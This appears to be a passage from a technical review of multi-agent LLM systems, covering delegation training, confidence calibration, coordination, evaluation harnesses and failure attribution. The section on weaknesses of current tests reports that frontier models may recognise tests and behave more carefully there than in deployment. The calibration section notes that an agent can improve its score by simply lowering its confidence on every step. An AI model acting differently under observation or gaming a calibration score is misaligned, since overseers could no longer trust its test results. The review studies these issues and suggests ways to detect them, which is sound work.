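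A limit on critical steps then gives the orchestrator a reason to delegate. As in MS-Eval, only the slowest parallel subagent counts toward the total. Suppose the bicycle report requires reading 20 annual reports, at five steps each. A single agent needs 100 steps. If four subagents read five reports each, the total is 26, including one step for the orchestrator to start them. If one subagent gets 17 reports and the others get one each, the total is 86. With a limit of 50 steps, only the even split finishes the task. The team chose training tasks that are hard to complete in sequence within the limit, such as searches across many sources, and never told the model to work in parallel.

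This design discourages delegation that saves no time, but it does little to prevent agents from wasting money, because ten subagents that all do the same five-step job use no more critical steps than one.

### What the swarm added

BrowseComp is a set of 1,266 questions with answers that are hard to find on the web. Kimi K2.5 answered 78.4% of them as a swarm and 60.6% as a single agent, but the single agent could run out of context. When it could discard its history and continue, it reached 74.9%, which reduced the swarm's advantage to 3.5 points. On WideSearch, which involves filling in large tables from the web, the swarm raised the score from 72.7% to 79.0% and reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times faster. The single agent couldn't discard its history in that test, so part of the gain may also have come from the swarm's greater room for context.

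Both sides of these comparisons used the trained model. The Kimi Team doesn't report how well a swarm did before the training, so the effect of the training is unknown. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, concludes that the published details aren't enough for anyone else to reproduce the method.

SwarmBench tests orchestrators with unfamiliar partners, because its subagents run on cheaper models from several companies. Gao and colleagues tested ten models as orchestrators on 50 tasks from WideSearch. Kimi K2.5 scored 12.1%, ninth among the ten, while GPT-5.4 scored 38.7%. Kimi K2.5's drop from 79.0% isn't all due to the partners, because the orchestrator couldn't use tools itself and the harness was different. But the other orchestrators worked under the same conditions, so practice with copies of itself doesn't seem to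 have given Kimi K2.5 a general advantage in managing other models.

### Learning delegation from examples

Lan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SearchSwarm*, tried to teach delegation to a much smaller model. They began with a harness that gives the agents four rules:

- The orchestrator delegates the search for information unless the subtask is so small that briefing a subagent would take more effort than it saves.
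- A brief explains why the subtask matters, what the orchestrator already knows, what remains uncertain and what it has tried.
- The orchestrator decides which lines of inquiry to pursue and settles conflicts between reports.
- Subagents cite a source for every important conclusion, so the orchestrator can check it.

On 200 BrowseComp questions, DeepSeek V3.2 scored 47.7% without subagents, 50.0% with a tool for calling them, and 57.7% with the tool and the full set of rules. The model could already delegate usefully, but it needed guidance on how. The smaller Tongyi DeepResearch never called a subagent even with the rules, so prompting alone wasn't enough for it.

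To create training data, Lan and colleagues recorded models answering research questions in the harness. In some runs they paired a strong orchestrator with a weaker subagent, which forced the orchestrator to check reports more carefully. They kept runs that ended with a correct answer, removed those with faults such as invented citations, and trained the small model to reproduce what the agents had written in the rest. A correct answer doesn't prove that the delegation was necessary, so the examples may also have taught the model to delegate too much. On BrowseComp, over 70% of the trained orchestrator's tool calls went to subagents.

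The training raised the BrowseComp score from 43.4% to 68.1%. Without the delegation tool, the trained model still scored 52.0% on the 200-question subset, compared with 43.5% for the original. About a third of the improvement therefore seems to come from better research habits, such as breaking a question into parts. The other two thirds combine skill at delegation with the extra space in the subagents' context windows. MiroThinker-1.7-mini, a model of the same size that manages its context in other ways, scores 67.9%.

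The benefits carried over to some new tasks. All the training questions had short answers, but the model's average on four benchmarks that require longer research answers rose from 50.0% to 64.2%. Training on the same examples also worked for a second small model, Qwen3-30B, which then scored 66.5% on the BrowseComp subset.

### Giving credit to the right agent

In *From Delegation to Coordination*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained the orchestrator and subagents together. This makes the team's result an unreliable measure of each subagent's report, because a team can succeed despite a misleading report or fail despite a good one. Moonshot avoided this problem by freezing the subagents. Wu, Liu and colleagues' method, LEAD-RL, instead uses a separate model to judge each report during training. This model receives the correct answer and the subagent's evidence, but not the team's final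 answer.

Suppose a team gets +1 for doing better than other attempts at the same question and −1 for doing worse. Ignoring an adjustment for the number of subagents, each subagent gets the following credit.

| Judgement of the subagent's report | Team did better | Team did worse |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | +1 | 0 |
| Neutral | +1 | −1 |
| Harmful | 0 | −1 |

The orchestrator always gets the team's full credit or blame. Wu and colleagues compared this approach with simpler kinds of reinforcement learning, all starting from a model already trained on examples.

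| Training | BrowseComp accuracy | Critical steps per question |
|---|---|---|
| Examples only | 72.5% | 403 |
| Examples, then reinforcement for the orchestrator only | 70.4% | 422 |
| Examples, then reinforcement with shared credit | 71.0% | 323 |
| Examples, then reinforcement with credit for each report | 73.5% | 244 |

The differences in accuracy are small enough that chance may explain some of them. The 40% reduction in critical steps between the first and last rows is more impressive, especially since speed wasn't part of the reward. Training only the orchestrator, as Moonshot did, brought no benefit, though this version lacked Moonshot's extra rewards for parallel work.

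Before this training, Ling-3-Flash scored 59.0% alone and 58.0% with subagents. Afterwards it scored 66.5% and 73.5%, so it had become better at research and had also learned to benefit from subagents. Larger models benefited from subagents without the training. In the same harness, subagents raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy from 67.4% to 75.3% and Qwen3.8-Max's from 63.2% to 72.3%. Training may therefore mainly give small models a skill that larger ones already have. Wu and colleagues didn't train the larger models, though, so training might improve them too.

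### Lessons from earlier runs

Gao and colleagues, who built SwarmBench, also tried to improve orchestrators without changing the models. Their method, SwarmExp, turns records of earlier runs into three kinds of advice and puts them in the orchestrator's prompt. "Skills" describe a workflow for a type of task, "tricks" are short practical tips, and "model cards" summarise how each available model has performed.

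With GPT-5.4 as the orchestrator, the score for finding the causes of software failures rose from 10.0% to 16.4%, and the score for survey articles rose from 48.2% to 54.7%. The score for web searches rose by 2.9 points and the score for questions about documents by only 0.3. Removing the model cards lowered the average the most, by 2.5 points. Providing profiles on request didn't improve results in DecisionBench, where agents rarely delegated, but an orchestrator in SwarmBench has to choose a model for every piece of work.

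The researchers drew the advice from runs on SwarmBench and then tested it on SwarmBench. If the runs and the tests share examples, some of the gain may come from remembering details of those examples. The advice does carry over to other models, at least on the same tasks. Advice from GPT-5.4's runs improved 14 of 16 results for four other orchestrators.

Transfer between tasks is much less reliable. The table shows scores for Claude Haiku 4.5 with lessons from different types of task.

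| Source of the lessons | Survey articles | Web searches |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.5% | 19.1% |
| Questions about documents | 49.4% | 11.4% |
| Software failures | 46.9% | 18.5% |
| Survey articles | 51.4% | 15.1% |
| Web searches | 41.3% | 23.6% |

Lessons from any of the tasks helped with survey articles, which suggests that some advice about planning and combining results is general. Web searches benefited only from lessons about web searches, and advice from the document questions cut the web search score by 40%. A developer who reuses advice should therefore first check that the new task resembles the old one.

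### Rewarding honest forecasts

Telling agents to look for bugs lowered their estimates of success without clearly helping them tell good work from bad. In October 2026, Hathidara published an attempt to train better estimates. At each step t, the agent states a confidence cₜ along with its next action. The target is

cₜ ≈ P(Y = 1 | hₜ),

where Y is 1 if the whole attempt eventually succeeds and 0 if it fails, and hₜ is everything the agent has seen so far. A sensible action may still belong to a doomed attempt, so the target concerns the final outcome and not whether the current step is correct.

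The main reward for a forecast is based on the Brier score:

reward = 1 − (cₜ − Y)².

An agent does best under this rule by stating its true chance. If that chance is 20%, a forecast of 20% earns an average of

0.2 × (1 − 0.64) + 0.8 × (1 − 0.04) = 0.84,

while a forecast of 80% earns only 0.48. Hathidara let a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, attempt each task six times in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. The outcome of each attempt provided the label for all its steps. The training also rewarded success at the task, as well as forecasts that weren't all alike or all near 0% or 100%.

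The expected calibration error, which is the average gap between stated confidence and the actual success rate among steps with similar confidence, fell from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12 in four versions of the training. But an agent could achieve much of this improvement by lowering its confidence on every step, because only 6% of all steps belonged to successful attempts. Average confidence did fall, from 48% to between 8% and 16%.

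### Separating foresight from difficulty and elapsed steps

AUROC can be misleading here too. Attempts end once the agent reaches the goal, so failing ones run longer, and a late step probably belongs to a failure. When Hathidara counted all steps, a formula that only lowers the confidence score with each step matched or beat the trained agents' AUROC.

Differences in difficulty between tasks can also raise AUROC. Suppose an agent solves one task in five of six attempts and another in one of six, and always estimates its chance of success at 83% on the first and 17% on the second. At the first step, the six successful and six failed attempts form 36 pairs. The successful attempt has the higher estimate in 25 pairs, the same estimate in ten and the lower estimate in one. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is (25 + 5) ÷ 36 = 0.83, even though the estimates don't distinguish successful from failed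 attempts at the same task.

Hathidara therefore calculated AUROC in four ways. The results are for ALFWorld, and the first three rows cover only the first three steps of each attempt.

| Steps compared | What can raise the score | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any successful attempt with any failed one | Difficulty, elapsed steps, foresight | 0.69 | 0.74–0.79 |
| Average confidence on different tasks | Difficulty | 0.83 | 0.85–0.90 |
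| Successful and failed attempts at the same task | Elapsed steps, foresight | 0.61 | 0.59–0.66 |
| The same, but only at the same step | Foresight | – | No significant change |

The agent mainly learned to recognise hard tasks sooner. At the first step, AUROC across all attempts rose from 0.56 to between 0.64 and 0.70.

The training method may explain this pattern. When all six attempts at a task fail, lower confidence earns a higher reward at every step, including the first. The agent learns from these attempts that the task is hard, but it has no successful attempt to compare with the failures.

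In a second game, TextWorld, the agent did gain some foresight. AUROC between attempts at the same task rose by 0.27 at the first step and by 0.07 over the first three steps, then the gain faded. All attempts at a task start from the same text, so the first-step gain must come from recognising a good or bad first move. A larger, 14-billion-parameter model also improved in ALFWorld, where its AUROC rose from 0.70 to 0.73. Each agent was trained and tested in the same game, so the study doesn't show whether an agent that learns to judge itself at household chores could also judge its own code.

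### Combining confidence with a record

Instead of training an agent to give better estimates, a developer can correct its estimates with its past results. Wang and Shu (2026), in *MetaCogAgent*, do this with three agents that specialise in reasoning, retrieval and coding. Each agent's confidence in a task is

confidence = 0.6 × stated confidence + 0.4 × past success rate on that type of task.

An agent keeps a task if its calculated confidence is at least 0.5. Otherwise, the other agents calculate their own confidence, and the most confident one gets the task if it reaches 0.5. If none does, all three agents solve the task and take a weighted vote.

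In one example, the coding agent has to write a program that calculates the average of a probability distribution and check it against the exact formula. It states a confidence of 0.45, but its past success rate in mathematics is only 0.27. Its combined confidence is

0.6 × 0.45 + 0.4 × 0.27 = 0.38,

so it offers the task to the others. The retrieval agent comes to 0.21 and the reasoning agent to 0.72. The reasoning agent takes the task and solves it.

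If an agent's stated confidence and its record differ by more than 0.3, the system raises the threshold for keeping a task by a fifth of the difference. For example, an agent that states 0.9 but has succeeded only 20% of the time has a combined confidence of 0.62, which would normally be enough. The difference of 0.7 raises the threshold to 0.64, so the agent passes the task on. After each task, the agent's record moves a tenth of the way towards 1 for a success or 0 for a failure.

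Unlike the delegation rule, this method compares an agent with its peers only when the agent's own confidence is low, so an agent with 0.55 confidence keeps a task even if a peer would have 0.9.

Wang and Shu report 82.4% accuracy on 700 tasks, compared with 65.3% for a single agent and 77.1% for a vote among all three agents. The evidence is weak because there was only one run, GPT-4 both wrote and solved the tasks, and the agents differed only in their instructions. After each task, the system also received feedback on whether its answer was right, usually based on an answer key that nobody would have in real work.

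Some of the figures also don't fit together. Wang and Shu report that the system made 1,382 calls to the model, but one self-assessment and one solution for each task already make 1,400. Asking two other agents about each of the 218 delegated tasks would bring the total to at least 1,836, so the claim that the system saves calls is doubtful. Without delegation, the system scored 77.3%, while agents that took turns scored 61.8%. Each agent solved whatever it received in both cases, and Wang and Shu don't explain the 15.5-point gap. Either something other than delegation produced most of the gain, or one of the figures is wrong.

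Using track records is still reasonable, since a record can correct for an agent that always overrates itself at mathematics. But the record can't distinguish between two mathematics tasks, so any difference in the agent's estimated chance of success on them has to come from its stated confidence. A new peer also has no record until another agent tries it. *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026) studies agents that repeatedly choose between two peers with unknown success rates, and proposes an algorithm that encourages them to explore.

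### Training peers to coordinate

Peer agents that train together can develop habits that work only within their own team. In *Training Generalizable Collaborative Agents via Strategic Risk Aversion*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) attribute this partly to free-riding. For example, one agent may learn to wait while the other does all the work. If it is later paired with another agent that has learned to wait, nothing gets done. Their training method favours strategies that are less vulnerable to a partner's behaviour. They report reliable cooperation with new partners on several tasks, including one for language models.

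Training can also help peers take on different roles. *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies* (2026) describes small models that play games together by choosing from a menu of actions. The untrained model earned almost nothing in two of the three games, even with the same menus. Each agent needed its own small set of trained weights, because agents that shared one set came to behave almost identically.

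Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, found that frontier agents struggled to coordinate with independently developed partners, even in very simple settings. They attribute this largely to the agents' poor understanding of the coordination problem and weak reasoning about what their partners believe. The agents also made poor use of the meanings of words, which can help unfamiliar agents settle on the same choice. For instance, if two agents on the bicycle report had to choose a kind of year without talking, each could pick the calendar year because that is what people usually mean by "year".

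## Software and protocols for testing agent teams

How researchers set up a test can determine how good a team looks. In CooperBench, peer agents more than doubled their success when they shared a repository. SwarmBench can't reveal needless delegation because its orchestrators have to delegate. Free software now handles much of the work of running such tests, but researchers still have to choose the setup themselves.

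### What a test has to include

A test of an agent team needs a task whose result someone can check, such as a table of import duties for a report on bicycles rather than a five-year sales forecast. The software has to start the agents and carry their messages, and the tester has to decide whether they work in separate folders or a shared one. The log should include what each agent received as well as what it wrote, because otherwise nobody can tell whether a mistake came from the agent's instructions or its work. The tester also has to count the whole team's spending and give the same task to a single agent with the same tools and budget.

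### Inspect

Inspect is a free testing framework that the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) develops with Meridian Labs. A test combines a set of tasks, an agent that attempts them and a scorer. UK AISI's guide, *Inspect*, lists over 200 ready-made tests. The framework can also run outside agents such as Claude Code and Codex. Agents can work in sandboxes, isolated environments that keep untrusted code away from other systems. UK AISI has helped other evaluators, including METR and Apollo Research, adopt these sandboxes.

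UK AISI's *Multi Agent* describes three ways to combine agents.

| Arrangement | What the second agent sees | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| Handoff | The conversation so far, without the first agent's standing instructions | Its full working history, unless the tester filters it |
| Agent as a tool | One piece of text | Its last message |
| Workflow | Whatever the tester's code passes on | Whatever the tester's code keeps |

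The choice affects which skills the test measures. After a handoff, the second agent can make up for a poor brief by reading the conversation. An agent used as a tool sees only the brief, so this arrangement better tests how well an orchestrator writes briefs. None of the three lets peers working at the same time message each other, so a tester who wants that would probably have to add a messaging tool.

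UK AISI's *Deep Agent* describes a ready-made orchestrator with subagents for research, planning and general work. By default, each subagent starts with only its brief and returns only a summary. The standard prompt instructs the agent to act on reasonable defaults instead of asking about every detail. A tester would need to change that instruction to find out whether agents ask for missing information. On shorter benchmarks, UK AISI saw no difference in performance among this orchestrator, a simple single agent and Claude Code, and it advises always measuring against the simple agent.

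An add-on, *multiagent-inspect*, lets an orchestrator read descriptions of its subagents, run them and ask them afterwards what they did. The subagents' answers may be wrong, so the tester still needs the log.

Inspect records tokens and model calls, and can calculate the cost if the tester supplies prices. UK AISI's *Setting Limits* explains how to cap all three. A limit on a subagent applies separately each time the subagent is called, so one with a limit of 100,000 tokens can use a million over ten calls. A fair comparison therefore also needs a limit on the whole attempt. Counting only output tokens would favour teams, which use much of their token budget to read messages. Inspect can instead count each input token as, say, a tenth of an output token.

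Its measure of working time leaves out waiting, but it can also miss commands that an outside agent runs by itself. The log shows every use of a subagent, but the tester has to define which uses were good decisions.

### Coding harnesses and tracing software

Open coding harnesses such as Codex and mini-SWE-agent run the agent and record its conversation and tool calls. They are made for doing work, so the tester has to add the answer key, the repeated runs and the single-agent baseline. The harness also limits what an orchestrator can do. In LangChain's Deep Agents harness, an orchestrator that calls an ordinary subagent has to wait for it to finish. The orchestrator can redirect or cancel only asynchronous subagents partway through, so testing whether it stops work that is going wrong requires asynchronous subagents.

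Tracing software records a run as a tree of operations called spans. If an orchestrator calls a subagent that searches the web, the search appears under the subagent's span, with its start and end times. These records typically include prompts, outputs, tool calls and token counts. OpenTelemetry is an open standard for them, and products such as LangSmith and Langfuse display them.

A trace contains only the operations that developers set the software to capture. It may leave out a change that another program made to a shared file, or reasoning that the model's provider hides. It also doesn't establish whether an answer is right. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoided some of these gaps by putting a small program between the agents and their models. The program copied every request and response without any change to the agents.

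### MCP and A2A

Agents and tools from different developers need a common format to work together. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, connects an agent to tools and data. A server sends the agent a list of tools, each with a name, a description and the inputs it accepts, and the agent calls the ones it needs. Testers can use MCP to give a team and a single agent the same tools, even when the two run in different harnesses.

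Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol Google introduced in 2025, lets agents communicate with each other. When one agent sends another a message, the recipient can reply at once or open a task. The task has a status, such as working, waiting for input, completed or failed, and the recipient returns its results as files or text. The recipient doesn't have to reveal its instructions, tools or reasoning. Companies can therefore keep these private, but a tester then can't see how the recipient produced its response.

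An agent can find out what another one offers by reading its agent card. A shortened card for an agent that could help with the bicycle report might look like this:

```json
{
  "name": "Trade Data Agent",
  "description": "Finds duties and trade statistics",
  "version": "1.2.0",
  "capabilities": { "streaming": true },
  "skills": [
    {
      "id": "import-duty",
      "name": "Import duty look-up",
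      "description": "Finds current duties in 60 countries",
      "tags": ["trade", "customs"],
      "examples": ["What is the duty on electric bicycles?"]
    }
  ]
}
```

The "capabilities" are technical features, in this case sending results bit by bit. The developer describes the abilities that matter for delegation under "skills", in their own words. As in Smith's contract net, the format includes no check that these descriptions are accurate. The developer may have tested the agent in only five countries, or the duties may be two years old. A digital signature on the card can prove who published it, but not that the agent works.

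A tester could ask the agent for 50 duties with known answers, including some that changed recently. If it gets 35 right, its success rate is 70%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 56% to 81%. An orchestrator can use that figure in the delegation rule, but it can't use the word "finds". The developer may later switch models, so the tester should record the version number and repeat the test when it changes.

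### Finding the agent and step that caused a failure

When a team of agents fails, its developers need to know which agent and which step caused the failure. Automated failure attribution is the attempt to identify them with software. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first benchmark for this task, Who&When, built from 184 failed runs. The paper defines a decisive error as a step where correcting the agent's mistake, and letting later steps adjust, would have made the run succeed. If a run has several such errors, the earliest one counts.

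Three experts spent about 84 hours labelling the runs and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels before they discussed them. The researchers then had language models look for the error in each log by reading it whole, reading it step by step, or repeatedly choosing the half they judged to contain the error. The best accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the agent responsible and 14.2% for identifying the step where the error occurred.

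Later methods do much better on the same runs. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) first maps which steps use information from earlier ones. It then lists suspicious steps, traces where each error came from and where it led, and checks whether correcting it would have saved the run. In one case, a team had to count the films that appeared in two rankings. A web agent retrieved the right table, but a second agent left out one film when comparing the rankings, so the team answered five instead of six. *DeFA* correctly identified the comparison as the source of the error.

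| Study | Failures | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 184 natural | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| Deng and colleagues | The same 184 | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| Chen and colleagues, with full logs and reruns | 220 natural | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| Deng and colleagues | 300 with an inserted error (89 for the agent) | 85.4% | 80.3% |

Part of the improvement may come from counting steps more exactly. With the same model, GLM-5.2, reading the whole log at once found the exact step in 17.9% of runs but came within one step in 46.7%. It came within three steps nearly as often as the new method (68.5% compared with 71.7%).

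The inserted errors come from a larger benchmark, Who&When Pro. According to *ReCast* (2026), the benchmark's creators added an error to a successful run and kept the run only if it then failed. This makes the label much more certain, but an inserted error may be easier to spot than a natural one. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a program that found the exact step in 90.9% of these runs, but the same method found it in only 27.1% of natural failures from the benchmark by Chen and colleagues.

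The program may have partly learned to recognise what inserted errors look like, since it still found 86.8% of them when Duan and colleagues hid the task descriptions and masked the content words. On agent systems it had not seen in training, it found 49.0%, no better than always blaming the last step (49.4%). When each system counted equally, it beat that rule by about 55% to 29%. Guo, Long and Zhang (2026), in *BLADE*, found a more obvious clue. In 636 of 811 runs by one system, the inserted error was the only step that didn't match the orchestrator's record of its instructions. They removed that record before testing their method.

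Complete logs make it easier to find the step that caused a failure. Using one method, Chen and colleagues identified that step in 30% of failures with complete logs, but in 17% when they hid the agents' inputs and the description of the system. A tester who sees only A2A messages has similarly incomplete information.

The two main benchmarks of natural failures also assign blame differently. Suppose the cost subagent reports an outdated duty, and the orchestrator is supposed to check it but doesn't. The subagent made the decisive error under the definition in Who&When. Chen and colleagues would blame the orchestrator, because the team could still have recovered until the orchestrator skipped the check. Developers could reasonably fix either agent, so disagreeing with a label isn't always a mistake.

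At present, attribution is most useful for deciding where to look first. On 126 natural failures averaging about nine steps, Duan and colleagues' program included the labelled step in its top three suggestions 78% of the time, compared with 35% for a random choice. Attribution can also be cheap. Guo and colleagues estimate that their method cost $1.90 in total for the 1,228 runs they examined.

### Choosing what to measure

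An overall success rate can't show which skill a team lacks. The table suggests a separate measure for each.

| Skill | Measure | What a good score leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether to delegate | Success lost through wrong decisions, based on how well each agent does the task alone | Whether the agent would decide as well with a different prompt or other peers |
| Choosing a peer | Share of subtasks that go to the peer with the best test results | Whether the better choices improve the final result |
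| Briefing | Subagent's success with the orchestrator's brief, compared with a complete one | Whether the separate results fit together |
| Using results | Share of planted errors that the orchestrator catches, and of correct results that it rejects | Whether it would notice natural errors, which may be less obvious |
| Coordination | Success when each agent has part of the instructions, compared with success when all have everything | Whether the agents cooperated or one of them did all the work |
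| Calibration | Gap between stated and actual success rates | Whether the agent can tell one task from another |
| Discrimination | AUROC, both across tasks and between attempts at the same task | Whether the agent acts on its estimates |

### Weaknesses of current tests

DecisionBench and MS-Eval ran each condition only once. If a team has a 50% chance of solving each of 100 tasks, its score in one run will fall between 40% and 60% about 95% of the time. Averaging five runs narrows the range to about 46% to 54%. Repetition is expensive, though. In UK AISI's tests with a limit of 50 million tokens, each attempt at a task cost about $10 on average, so five runs of 100 tasks for both a team and a single agent would cost $10,000. Lowering the limit saves money but can change the result. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limit changes both the measured ability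 of agents and the difficulty of the tasks they can solve.

Language models that act as judges add errors. By default, Inspect's standard judge is the model under test, which is a poor choice for an agent that overrates its own work. Grades for borderline answers can also change from run to run. If the software can't read a grade, it leaves that task out of the average. For example, if 60 answers out of 100 pass, 20 fail and 20 have no readable grade, the reported score is 75%, although the true figure could be anywhere from 60% to 80%.

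Many tests also use the same tasks. DecisionBench, Who&When and the benchmark by Chen and colleagues all use questions from GAIA, so a peculiarity of GAIA could affect all three. The models' training data may also include the answers to public questions. New tasks based on invented documents avoid both problems but are less realistic.

Results from one harness may not hold in another. Inspect makes this easier to check because it can give the same tasks to its own agents and to outside ones. Models that recognise a test are harder to deal with. Tomašev and colleagues cite evidence that frontier models can do this and adjust their behaviour in response. For example, an orchestrator might check its subagents' sources carefully in a test but not in deployment. Testers can look for such a difference without an answer key by comparing how often the orchestrator opens those sources in each setting.

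### A test of all three skills

The following design measures delegation, coordination and self-assessment in one run. It uses 120 small jobs like the bicycle report, each with its own folder of invented documents. Two agents on the same model, A and B, share each job as peers. For the bicycle report, A has to find the number of bicycles sold and the import duty, and B has to find the makers' revenue and the cost of a motor. A program then divides the revenue by the number sold to get a fifth figure, and checks all five.

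Agents A and B work in separate sandboxes and can message each other. Each can do a part of the task itself or hand it to C, a specialist on another model, which they know only from its agent card. C sees only the documents and its brief. The documents contain both calendar-year and financial-year figures, but only A is told in its instructions that the client wants the calendar-year ones.

Before the job, A's model and C each attempt every part ten times alone with complete instructions, to measure their actual chances of success. Before starting each part, A and B estimate their own chance of success and C's, then keep the part or hand it over. When a part is done, they estimate the chance that the result is correct. The table shows how one job might turn out if each handover counts as a loss of 5 percentage points in the chance of success.

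| Part | Actual chance: own / C's | Estimate: own / C's | Decision | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number sold (A) | 90% / 80% | 90% / 85% | Keep | 0 |
| Import duty (A) | 30% / 70% | 40% / 75% | Hand over | 0 |
| Revenue (B) | 50% / 80% | 75% / 70% | Keep | 25 points |
| Motor cost (B) | 70% / 40% | 60% / 80% | Hand over | 35 points |

Every decision makes sense given the estimates, so errors in the estimates caused both losses. B kept the revenue because it overrated itself, and would have handed it over if it had known its own chance was 50%. For the motor cost, B needed better information about C, because even if it had known its own chance, it would still have compared its own 70% with C's 75% after the handover cost.

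To measure coordination, the tester repeats the jobs with the client's wish in both sets of instructions. If the average price is right in 60% of the ordinary jobs and 85% of the repeated ones, having to pass on that one fact lowers the success rate by 25 percentage points. The tester can then check the log to see whether A never mentioned the year, B ignored the message, or B didn't tell C.

A single agent also does every job, with all the instructions and documents and the same total budget as the team. Each of the three arrangements does each of the 120 jobs five times, for a total of 1,800 runs. In one of the five runs of each job, the software doesn't ask for estimates, because stating them may change what the agents decide. Running a smaller set of jobs in a second harness would show whether the results depend on the first.

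If the agents succeed about half the time, the 480 parts in the 120 jobs are enough to give the 200 successes and 200 failures that Van Calster and colleagues cite. Most of the work is in the attempts beforehand, when the two agents each try every part ten times, for a total of 480 × 2 × 10 = 9,600 attempts. Ten attempts give only a rough figure for any one part, so the tester should average the losses over all the parts. To avoid the winner's curse, the tester can use five of each agent's attempts to decide which agent is better at a part and the other five to measure by how much.
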